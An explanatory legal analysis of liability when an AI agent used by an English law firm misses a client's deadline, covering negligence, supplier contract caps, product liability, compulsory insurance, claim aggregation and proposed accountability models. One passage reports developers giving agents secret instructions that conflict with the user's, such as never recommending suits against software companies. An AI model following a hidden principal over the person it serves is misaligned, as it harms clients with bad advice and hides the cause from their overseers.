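In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another person's wrong, and an AI is not a person. The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

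The bakery owner therefore has to show that a human was careless. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists failings that the taskforce thinks could make a lawyer negligent, such as not investigating a system before using it, not testing it for the task, and not reviewing its output. The bakery owner would probably succeed here. Software has confused British and American dates for decades, and a few lines of ordinary code could have flagged the invoice for a solicitor to read. If the firm did not keep the records it should have, the court may treat her evidence generously. An expert could also run the agent on the same invoice to see what it does.

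Her case is weaker if the mistake is unusual. Suppose the firm had tested the agent on thousands of invoices, and it misread this one because of a smudge in a way nobody anticipated. If a paralegal had made the same mistake, a court might well find the paralegal careless, and the firm would pay. With an agent, the firm can argue that no one was careless. The taskforce accepts that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. The client would then be worse off because the firm had replaced a paralegal with software.

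A court could close this gap by finding that the firm owed her a non-delegable duty, which would keep the firm responsible for the work whoever or whatever carried it out. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that someone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm caused by AI even if they used it without negligence. In the taskforce's example, a hospital trust cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the company that built its diagnostic tool. A firm that takes on a client's case has arguably accepted a similar responsibility, but the best-known examples of these duties concern hospitals and employers, and a court would have to extend them to law firms. Firms could settle the matter by promising in their contracts to answer for an agent's errors as if an employee had made them.

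The firm may also try to reduce what it pays by arguing contributory negligence, which lets a court cut damages when the claimant was partly at fault. It could argue this if the bakery owner had approved a summary of her claim, like the one Garfield.Law shows its clients, that gave the due date as 5 August. A 25% reduction would leave her with £6,750. Client approval, which protects clients from errors, can therefore also move some of the loss onto them.

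If a traditional firm had used the same software, she would have an easier case. A solicitor who runs a file is expected to know its deadline, so she could point to that solicitor's failure to check the date, and the firm would be vicariously liable for it. In practice either firm would probably settle a claim this clear. If not, she could complain to the Legal Ombudsman for free and avoid the legal costs of a court claim. The ombudsman is busy, however, and RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) reports that complaints rose by 37% in 2025/26.

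### When failing to use AI could be negligent

A traditional firm could also be at fault for not using AI, since the taskforce says professionals may be liable if a competent member of their profession would have used it. Its example is a solicitor in a large commercial case who never advises the client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a huge volume of documents.

That example is modest, since lawyers in such cases have used document-review software for years. A solicitor who reads a short contract without AI is in no danger of being found negligent for that. Niya Phiri, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told the Law Gazette that a "tipping point" will come at which AI becomes part of judging whether a solicitor met the standard. That point may come early for deadlines, because software that calculates dates is cheap and the harm from missing a deadline is often irreversible.

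Following common practice does not always protect a firm from liability. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), Hong Kong solicitors lost a client's money by following the usual local method of completing a property sale. The Privy Council held them negligent because the risk was obvious and they could easily have avoided it. If most AI-run firms came to let their agents track deadlines with no separate check, a court could still find that practice negligent.

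### What the firm can recover from the software company

After paying the client, the firm will want to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Its rights depend mainly on the supply contract, and Browne Jacobson warns in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* that most AI software providers significantly limit their liability. A common cap is the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

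Suppose the firm pays £1,000 a month and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £12,000. That covers the bakery owner's £9,000 if the firm can prove that the supplier broke the contract. This may be hard to prove, because suppliers usually tell customers to check the output, and the firm did not. If the same fault has cost 1,000 clients £9,000 each, the firm owes £9 million and can recover at most £12,000. English law lets a court strike down an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but judges are reluctant to interfere in deals between businesses.

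A company that builds a legal product on another company's model has the same problem with its own supplier. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls such developers the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass their liability to customers on to the model's maker.

Some supply contracts go further and make the customer indemnify the supplier, which means paying any claims that third parties bring against the supplier. The SRA's insurance rules allow a policy to exclude liability that a firm accepts in a contract for goods or services it uses. If the bakery owner sued the supplier and the supplier claimed under the indemnity, the firm might have to pay from its own funds.

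The client would struggle to sue the supplier herself, because she has no contract with it and English law rarely makes a company liable for a stranger's purely financial loss unless it accepted responsibility towards that person. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the taskforce thinks developers may owe a duty when they know their product will serve a specific purpose, but makers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for uses they could not foresee.

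### An app with a disclaimer

An unlicensed app could not lawfully conduct the claim for her, but it could tell her the deadline and draft the papers for her to file. Suppose its agent tells her she has until August, and she files in July. Under the app's terms, it is not a lawyer, it can make mistakes and its owner accepts no liability.

The owner cannot escape liability simply by blaming the chatbot. The taskforce considers that a business may be responsible for false information if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, and the app's whole business is giving answers. The client would still have to prove carelessness, and she could not rely on vicarious liability. Even if the exclusion of liability fails, the notice that the app is not a lawyer may weaken her claim, because a court may expect less skill from a cheap tool than from a solicitor.

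Whether the exclusion binds the bakery owner depends on why she used the app. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that supplies a service to a consumer cannot exclude its liability for failing to use reasonable care and skill. It can cap what it pays, but an unfair cap does not bind the consumer. The bakery owner would have these rights if she had used the app to recover £9,000 she had lent a friend. She was collecting a business debt, so she is not a consumer, and the app's terms bind her if they are reasonable.

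The House of Lords applied a similar test of reasonableness in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990). A surveyor had negligently valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation, and had disclaimed responsibility to her. The judges refused to enforce the disclaimer after considering the parties' bargaining power, whether the buyer could practically have got advice elsewhere, how hard the task was, and who could better bear the loss. The last two factors favour the bakery owner, because reading a date is easy and the app's owner could insure against mistakes. But the buyer in *Smith* had paid for a professional's valuation, while the bakery owner chose a cheap app over Garfield, whose reminder letter costs £2.

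In the United States, whether a liability waiver is valid depends on the state, and an arbitration clause may bind a consumer even where a waiver does not. The Texas and Utah disclaimer rules concern unauthorised practice, so they do not determine whether a waiver is valid. Lawyers have less freedom than apps to limit their liability. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(h) forbids a lawyer to limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice, and English law firms may not limit their liability below the minimum insurance they must carry.

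Even if she wins, she may collect nothing, because the app's owner is not required to carry insurance. The SRA's Compensation Fund would not help her either. RPC describes it as a fund of last resort for losses from a solicitor's dishonesty or failure to account for money, so it also would not help the client of a licensed firm that made an honest mistake.

### Product liability covers injuries but not lost claims

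Under product liability, the injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that a human was careless. The manufacturer pays even if it took every reasonable care.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) expressly applies this regime to software, including AI systems. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a start date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

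However, under the new rules only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm. The European Parliament's summary lists death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. It leaves out purely financial loss, invasion of privacy, discrimination, and damage to property that the owner uses only for work.

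If an engineering agent sold in France designed a storage floor for a baker there and the floor collapsed, the baker could claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive for a broken leg but not for crushed ovens. If a legal agent lost the baker a €9,000 claim, the baker would get nothing under the directive. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove carelessness in other cases, but the EU dropped it. Britain's law on defective products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also excludes purely financial loss.

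American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used to assess defendants for bail was not a product under New Jersey law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, treating the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parties later settled. *Raine v OpenAI*, in which parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide, was pending in California in July 2026.

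Whether a court calls the agent a product may matter little for legal work. Most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, so the bakery owner's claim would probably fail even if the court did. The same rule could hinder a product claim by Nippon Life, which wants OpenAI to repay its legal costs.

### What English insurance has to cover

The SRA's insurance rules put the client of a licensed English firm in a much stronger position. The firm's policy must cover at least £3 million per claim, or £2 million if the firm is neither a company nor an alternative business structure. It must also cover unlimited legal defence costs and compensation ordered by the Legal Ombudsman, and it cannot cap total payouts for the year.

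The firm may have to pay all or most of a £9,000 loss itself, because insurance policies usually require the firm to pay the first part of each claim, called the excess. If the firm doesn't pay the excess within 30 days of the due date, the client can notify the insurer, which must then pay it.

Insurers cannot refuse a claim on the ground that the firm gave false answers about its AI when it applied for cover, although they may recover money from whoever was responsible. They may exclude only the losses on a fixed list, which does not mention AI. The list includes computer failures, but that exclusion cannot remove cover for the firm's ordinary liability to clients. An insurer therefore could not refuse to pay for the bakery owner's missed deadline by calling it a computer failure.

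These insurance rules do not apply to solicitors who work outside authorised firms, so clients of an unregulated business such as Kyra Law depend on whatever cover it chooses to buy. An authorised firm's policy must also cover service companies that the firm or its principals own, but an agent developer owned by outside investors would normally need its own policy.

### What insurers have said about AI

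English insurers have so far asked firms about their use of AI but have not charged more for it. Early in 2026 a firm's owner told the Law Gazette, "I couldn't believe the number of questions on the renewal form". Marc Rowson of the broker Lockton said that insurers want to know about accuracy, data security and precautions, and that the vast majority are keen for firms to use AI. The broker Gallagher (2026) gives a sample question about how a firm chose its AI tool and whether it had reviewed the supplier's terms.

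The Law Gazette reported in September that basic cover had cost 11% less in 2025/26, on average, as a share of firms' fee income. Lockton's *Solicitors' Professional Indemnity Insurance Market Report* (2026) attributes the favourable market to competition, better profits and higher investment income, so the lower prices do not show that insurers consider AI safe. Howden's *1 April 2026 solicitors' PII renewal review* (2026) found no significant AI-related claims yet, but Howden expects them soon. Many claims arrive years after the mistake, so the lack of claims so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. In April 2026, 44% of firms took policies longer than a year, up from 9% in 2023, which commits their insurers for longer while AI use is growing.

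Frank Maher, a solicitor at Keystone Law, expects insurers to seek exclusions for AI eventually, as they did for cyber losses. The SRA would have to change its rules before insurers could exclude AI from the compulsory cover. Insurers have more freedom over the extra cover that many firms buy, and over cover for unregulated companies. Browne Jacobson notes that professional policies commonly exclude cases in which the customer has signed away its right to recover from a supplier, and a cap on the supplier's liability signs away part of that right.

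American insurers have moved faster. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that in January 2026 an industry body introduced a standard exclusion for generative AI in general business liability policies. That exclusion concerns injury, property damage and advertising claims, so it would not affect a claim over a lawyer's missed deadline. Changes to the policies that cover technology companies' errors matter more. Some insurers now decline to cover liability for AI output, so an app's owner might be uninsured for a mistake that harms a customer.

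### One fault and 1,000 lost claims

Suppose paralegals at a traditional firm handle 1,000 debts a year, each worth £9,000, and misread the deadline in 1% of them. About ten clients a year lose their claims, which are worth about £90,000 in total. The number falls between 4 and 16 in nearly every year, so an insurer can easily price the risk.

Now suppose one agent handles all 1,000 debts, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes it miss every deadline. The average loss is still £90,000 a year, but it comes from a single £9 million loss once every 100 years on average, with no losses in the other years. The firm would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the risk is low.

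How much the insurer pays after the faulty update depends on whether the 1,000 losses count as one claim or 1,000. The table assumes cover of £3 million for each claim and an excess of £2,000:

| | Counted as one claim | Counted as 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays as excess | £2,000 | £2 million |
| Insurer pays | £3 million | £7 million |
| Still owed to clients | £5,998,000 | Nothing |
| Each client receives if the firm cannot pay the rest | About £3,000 | £9,000 |

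If the firm could not pay the £2 million excess, the insurer would have to pay it. A single claim therefore costs the insurer much less and leaves the clients much worse off.

The leading decision on counting claims is the UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017). A solicitors' firm had released investors' money to the developer of two holiday resorts, in Turkey and Morocco, allegedly without the security it had promised. Colledge, in *A welcome decision on aggregation*, counts 214 claims totalling more than £10 million, against a limit of £3 million per claim. The insurer argued that they were all one claim, under wording that combines claims from similar mistakes "in a series of related matters or transactions". The judges said that the claims within each resort were related on the facts as they then appeared, but that the two resorts were not related to each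 other. The insurer could therefore owe up to £6 million.

The 1,000 debts are unrelated, so this wording would not let an insurer combine the claims. But the SRA also lets insurers combine claims that arise from "one act or omission", which does not require the clients' matters to be related. An insurer would argue that releasing the faulty update was the one act. The clients would reply that each missed deadline was a separate failure by the firm.

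The Court of Appeal read similar wording narrowly in 2021, in a case that Insurance Law Monthly's *Liability insurance* analyses. A partner in a solicitors' firm had stolen from clients over many years, and the court refused to treat thefts from different clients as one series of related acts. The insurer has a better argument when software causes the losses, because they all result from the same update. No English court appears to have decided the point.

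Insurers also face the risk that one AI fault will cause losses at many firms at once. If 50 firms used the same faulty agent and each lost 1,000 claims, their insurers would owe at least £150 million at about the same time. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of Slaughter and May, expect insurers to start modelling the effects of a flaw in a widely used AI platform and to strengthen the clauses that combine claims. In England, insurers can strengthen those clauses only in cover above the compulsory minimum, because the SRA fixes how far the minimum policy may combine claims.

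The SRA could respond without new rules, since it already requires firms to hold "adequate and appropriate" cover as well as the minimum. For an AI-run firm, that could mean enough to pay every client whom a single fault might affect before anyone noticed it. Garfield's clients had started about 600 claims by the time of its court win. If one fault had destroyed 600 claims worth £5,000 on average, the clients would have lost £3 million, which the minimum would just cover if the losses were treated as a single insurance claim. At ten times that volume, the minimum would cover a tenth of the losses.

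## Competing models for assigning responsibility

Somebody has to bear the £9,000 loss from the missed deadline in the bakery owner's case, and whoever bears it has a reason to prevent the next one. Lawmakers, regulators and scholars have proposed six main options: the professional who signs the work, the firm, the software's developer, the client, a licensed AI system, and whoever deploys the agent, even if that party took every care. A smaller group would make the agent a legal person responsible for its own actions.

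### A named professional answers for everything

Most professional regulators take this position. The SRA's August warning notice applies it to solicitors, and Illinois's therapy law applies it to therapists. Texas lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell the patient and stay within the scope of their licence, according to the American Medical Association. In January 2026, California's Senate was due to vote on a bill that would require lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) reported.

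Supporters point out that a named professional has passed exams, appears on a public register and can lose their livelihood. Lovén suggests a stricter version, a credential that would make its holder strictly liable for every AI output they sign, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody was careless.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) makes the best-known argument against concentrating blame on the human in an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

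One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early reports blamed the operators, who had shut off the pumps that were cooling the reactor. But no instrument showed them directly how much cooling water was left, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. After the autopilot disconnected, the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft.

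The argument does not fit most disciplinary cases against lawyers so far. The lawyers in *Mata* chose to use a chatbot and could have found every fake case with a simple search. The argument fits an employee of an AI-run firm much better. Suppose a firm hires a solicitor to approve 18,000 documents a year in 1,500 hours, or five minutes each. The firm sets the number, another company writes the agent, and she can change neither. If a wrong date gets through, the regulator will find her name on the document.

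Defenders of the rule reply that she can refuse to sign, and that the threat to her licence gives her a reason to. A partner can refuse, but an employee who often does so may lose her job. Philip Young of Garfield.Law is in a stronger position because he helped design the system and can slow it down. The rule is therefore fair when the named person can change the agent, limit the workload and stop the service. An employee who can do none of these should answer only for her own carelessness.

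*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an article in the medical journal *JAMA* that the investment firm Khosla Ventures has posted on its site, rejects the American College of Physicians' view that AI should only support doctors. It argues that AI alone may do better at the cognitive parts of medicine. If so, a doctor required to approve each decision would be answering for work they could not improve.

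Such a rule can also treat similar professionals differently. Illinois's law leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional. *Governing AI for Mental Health* notes that if a psychologist and a psychiatrist used the same tool to treat the same patient, only the psychologist would face the extra liability.

### The firm answers through its systems

A firm has more control than most of its employees because it chooses the agents and decides how much checking to pay for. It also keeps the profit. The SRA's code for firms holds firms accountable for work they carry out through employees and contractors, and makes managers jointly responsible for the firm's compliance. Audit regulators in Britain and the United States also put much of their effort into firms' quality controls.

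In medicine, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel take a similar view in an April 2026 JAMA article. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the institution deploying an AI system should carry "real responsibility" and must test it on its own patients. He cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold at another hospital.

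Courts can reach a similar result without new laws. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

One objection to judging a firm by its systems is that responsibility can spread too widely inside the firm, as the PCAOB's chairman said of Arthur Andersen, but a rule like the American one for audits can make the chief executive answer for quality control. A harder problem is that English law does not hold a firm vicariously liable for software, so a client may get nothing from a firm with good systems. This approach therefore suits professional discipline better than compensation.

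### The developer answers

Supporters of developer liability want developers to have a financial reason to fix faults in their models, because one correction can fix the same fault at every firm that uses the model, and no law firm can make that correction. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal routes that scholars have proposed, product liability and unjust enrichment. Unjust enrichment would let a court take away profits that a developer made unfairly at other people's expense.

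Developers can also influence an agent in ways its users cannot see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a company that gives its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. A human agent who put someone else's wishes before those of the person they served would breach the duty of loyalty. For example, a developer that fears lawsuits might tell its legal agent never to recommend suing a software company. The client would get bad advice, and her solicitor might never learn why. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that existing law on agents lacks adequate tools for dealing with such hidden influence, but favours adapting it over abandoning it.

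Some of this liability already exists. The EU's new product liability rules cover software but not purely financial loss. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent.

Developers of general-purpose models object that they cannot foresee every use or make a law firm read the instructions. If they had to pay for every bad answer, they might stop their models from answering legal questions, and people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose that help.

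*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility case by case, according to who planned the work. If the user planned it and the AI was only a tool, product liability would apply. If the system planned it much as an independent contractor would, the developer could be liable for fault. Telling these cases apart depends on records, and the paper argues that courts should not treat missing records as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

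Even good records may not be enough to identify one culprit. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms where thousands of agents interact and learn strategies from one another, so no single person's choice explains the harm. In such cases, it proposes examining the platform's decision to allow unmoderated interaction.

### The user accepts the risk

Texas already exempts legal software that carries a disclaimer, and Utah is considering a similar rule. Supporters argue that adults should be allowed to choose cheap, imperfect help, especially if they would otherwise have none. The National Center for State Courts says that legal technology offers affordable help at any hour and to more people than lawyers can serve one-on-one.

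Supporters may still want injured users to be compensated. Bednarz and Byram (2025), in *Regulating AI in the Delivery of Consumer-Facing Legal Services*, report that several experts at a meeting they organised preferred private lawsuits to penalties for unauthorised practice. Bednarz and Byram point out that providers can insure against product defect claims but not against claims of unauthorised practice. Moving disputes from licensing law to ordinary liability could therefore make it easier for users who win their cases to collect.

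A notice that an AI tool can make mistakes may have less effect once people have used the tool and seen a series of answers that look right. Margaret Hagan of Stanford's Legal Design Lab studied how people use AI for legal problems. Most participants trusted the tools moderately at the start and more after using them. Some thought Google was infallible, and some relied on the answer completely.

A better notice would include a question the user can answer. In the missed-deadline case, "Was this invoice due on 5 August?" might have prevented the loss, while a general warning would not have. But no notice could help the user detect a misreading of the law.

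### The AI system holds a licence

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing medical AI much as states license doctors and nurses. Federal approval of medical software works best for narrow tools from one manufacturer, but a general system may combine one company's model, another's adjustments and a third's plug-ins. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a process in which the system would pass tests of defined skills, then work under supervision at approved hospitals in a kind of residency. Its licence would list the tasks and patients it could handle and how independently. A digital licensing board would rerun the tests each year, and could put the system on probation, order changes or withdraw its licence.

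Bergman and his co-authors would require an AI system to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three stages of the American medical licensing exam. After a supervised period, it might earn a renewable licence to take medical histories and recommend next steps in one clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Congress would create a national office to run the scheme, and developers' fees would pay for it.

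In law, Bednarz and Byram similarly suggest that regulators could certify AI tools that reach a set score on public tests and exempt them from unauthorised-practice rules.

State bills mostly license the company that runs the system. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, would create three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, from a group that drafts bills for conservative state legislators, is similar. A version reached Iowa in 2026 as Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766*, but it does not appear to have passed. It would require:

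- insurance equivalent to that of a human specialist, plus a bond of at least $50,000 for claims that insurance does not cover;
- a copy of every version of the system, which the company must keep for two years after first using it;
- a medical director to oversee safety, who would not be professionally liable for the system's outputs.

Iowa's bill would hold the company to the standard of a reasonable human clinician. It would also make regulation hard to tighten, because any significant new restriction would need two-thirds of the board's votes and written evidence of a safety risk. If the board didn't decide on an application by its deadline, usually 90 days, the company would get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements.

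In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), editors at the JAMA journals, call Bressman's proposal a "clever thought experiment" and warn that regulators would have to define the responsible parties and find enough expertise. Utah's AI office had five staff and had taken on only three companies in roughly its first two years. Evidence is also limited, and *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) identifies only one published prospective trial of AI prescribing autonomously.

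Bressman and colleagues propose a sliding scale of liability. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the system worked under supervision or did higher-risk tasks, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence. Some legislators reject the idea outright. Delaware passed a law in April 2026 that forbids licensing a nonhuman entity as a doctor or nurse, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026).

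### Whoever deploys the agent pays regardless of fault

Under this model, the bakery owner would have to show that the firm's agent lost her claim, but not that anyone was careless, and the firm's insurer would pay. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises a version by Anat Lior, who starts from the rule that employers answer for their employees' wrongs. Lior would hold the people behind an agent strictly liable and allow joint liability between developer and deployer. The review cautions that most of this scholarship relies on common law and neglects other legal systems.

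Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that someone can compensate a harmed client. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes one option in which every agent would carry insurance, and the insurer would compensate the victim before recovering the money from whoever was at fault. The client would not have to wait for the firm and its supplier to settle who was responsible.

Strict liability also changes how much checking is worthwhile, because the firm pays for every loss without a court having to decide what a reasonable firm would have done. Suppose a ten-minute check costs £37.50 and catches 70% of errors. If an agent's errors lose 1% of £9,000 claims, each check saves £63 on average, so the firm has a reason to check them all. If they lose only 0.1%, each check saves £6.30, and the firm would do better to skip the checks and compensate the few clients who lose out.

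*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that making someone pay cannot deter harm they had no practicable way to prevent. But making the firm pay still compensates the client, and the cost affects whether the firm uses an agent for that work at all. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is £9 per claim. A firm could easily absorb that in a fee of several hundred pounds, but not in a £7.50 charge for a letter.

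Insurance weakens the incentive, because the insurer pays most of each loss. Insurers could restore it by charging higher premiums for worse agents, but English insurers do not yet appear to do this. England probably has the closest existing system, in which law firms must carry insurance but clients must still prove fault. Many American states considered bills on liability for AI in health care in 2026, but none had passed by mid-year, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

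### Registering agents and licensing private regulators

A client with a right to compensation still has to find the defendant. States require companies to register an address and a representative so that people know where to send legal papers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026), a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that AI agents register too, and that businesses be required to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. Revoking the registration would then cut the agent off from customers.

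Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a privacy-protecting design in which each agent would carry an identifier that works like a number plate. Most people would learn little from it, but an injured person could ask a registry to trace the agent to a legal person. Tracing is complicated because software can be copied, split into versions, merged or run for only a fraction of a second. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers of registration, from a basic identifier to full registration with a bond, and expects the records to help insurers price the risk. Kolt (2026) also treats visibility as a principle for governing agents, alongside liability and inclusivity.

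Registration would add little for a client of Garfield.Law, who already knows which firm to sue. It would help someone who relied on an app with no clear owner, or a business that received legal papers from an unknown agent.

Hadfield's other proposal, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have private regulators write the detailed rules. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum error rate, and license competing regulators. Each AI company would choose one and follow its technical requirements. Earlier, in 2016, Hadfield and Deborah Rhode, a Stanford law professor, argued for regulating legal businesses as well as individual lawyers and for opening the legal market to other providers.

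England already has a limited form of competition between regulators. A conveyancing firm can choose between the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, and the Legal Services Board oversees both. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield would require regulators to keep showing the government that their methods achieve the required results. That would be difficult in law, where nobody systematically measures how often ordinary lawyers make mistakes.

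### Legal personality for AI

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law that would let AI agents run companies with legal personality.

Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering a similar plan. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), by Norm Ai's chief executive and Delaware's secretary of state, calls for a sandbox trial of an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC). *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* (The Innovation Attorney) explains that an agent would make the company's decisions, and one person or corporation would be the company's sole member. The agent's signature would bind the company only if a compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within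 its authority. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), needs a three-fifths vote in each house, and there is no sign that it has passed.

Supporters think that companies set up for AI agents, which *How to Count AIs* calls "A-corps", would make the agents easier to hold to account. The paper argues that each A-corp would give a shifting collection of software copies a single legal identity. Owners would have limited liability, but courts could still hold them personally liable in some cases, and legislators could remove that protection if it caused problems.

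Most regulators and many scholars are unconvinced that AI agents should have legal personality. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she says, nonhuman legal persons such as companies and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such human behind it. Hadfield and colleagues add that existing law may be enough, and that owners could use personality to shift liability onto an agent.

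The bakery owner would gain little from suing an AI-run company with no money. Hadfield accepts that an AI with legal personality would need assets or insurance. But insurance bought by the law firm could pay the bakery owner just as well, without creating a new kind of legal person. Another concern is that one author of Delaware's plan would run the scheme and the other founded the company building it, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

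*Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes narrower proposals for "law-following" AI, which avoid the question of ownership. The AI would have a legal duty to refuse illegal orders without becoming a legal person. This might prevent some harm, but it would not compensate anyone harmed.

### Four tests of the six models

The table applies four tests to each model, mainly with the missed deadline in mind.

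| Who answers | Can they prevent the error? | Can they pay? | Would a penalty deter them? | Can the client find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named professional | Only with time to check and power over the agent | Rarely alone; usually through the firm's insurance | Yes, strongly, because a licence is at stake | Yes, on a public register |
| Firm | Yes, by choosing, testing and limiting the agent | Usually, up to the insured limit | Yes, through claims, fines or loss of authorisation | Yes |
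| Developer | Yes for faults in the software, but often not for misuse | Large companies can; start-ups may not | Yes, unless contracts cap its liability | Sometimes, but the firm's brand may hide it |
| User | Only if the error concerns facts she knows | She bears the loss herself | Hardly, because she cannot see most errors | There is nobody else to find |
| Licensed AI system | Testing and supervision would catch some faults | Only through its operator or developer | The operator would be; the software would not | Yes, if the register is public |
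| Deployer, regardless of fault | Yes, if it controls the agent | Yes, up to the insured limit | Yes, but less if insurance is cheap | Only if the law makes it identify itself |

No model passes all four tests in every case. Holding the firm responsible comes closest in cases like the missed deadline, and strict liability would remove that model's main weakness, the client's need to prove carelessness. Holding the user responsible does worst, so notices alone are a poor replacement for the other models. Holding a named professional responsible also does badly on prevention when that person has no control over the agent, whatever penalties the regulator threatens.

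### Which models combine and which conflict

Several models can be combined because they deal with different consequences of the same error. After the missed deadline, the firm's insurer could pay the client without proof of fault, then seek repayment from the developer if its software was defective. The regulator could examine the firm's testing, and discipline the solicitor only if she had ignored a warning or approved work she had the time and power to check. This would work only if the law limited supply contracts that cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. Otherwise the firm's insurer would bear nearly all the cost of a fault that only the developer could fix.

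Licensing can be combined with strict liability, so that the licence specifies which tasks an agent may perform and strict liability determines who pays when it fails at one of them. Bednarz and Byram also suggest that regulators could require providers of legal AI to carry insurance, which would make a notice to users less harmful.

A notice that moves the loss to the user conflicts with strict liability, which moves it to the deployer. Iowa's bill combines a notice with a licence. Damages for pain and suffering would be capped for a company that held a provisional licence and gave patients the required notices, unless it had been grossly negligent or worse. The cap would give patients less protection while the evidence about the system was weakest.

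Making a named professional responsible for every output conflicts with licensing AI to work unsupervised, because the professional would be signing for decisions nobody had reviewed. Bressman's sliding scale avoids this conflict by moving liability to the developer as supervision ends. Lovén's strictly liable signatory could also become the crumple zone Elish describes, unless the signatory owned the firm or the firm's insurance covered the whole loss.

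The choice of accountability model also affects whether anyone admits a mistake. A solicitor who could lose her licence over any error an AI agent makes has a reason to keep quiet about a faulty update. If the firm's insurer paid clients regardless of fault, and the regulator punished concealment more severely than the error, she would have a reason to report it the same day, while some of the other clients could still file in time.
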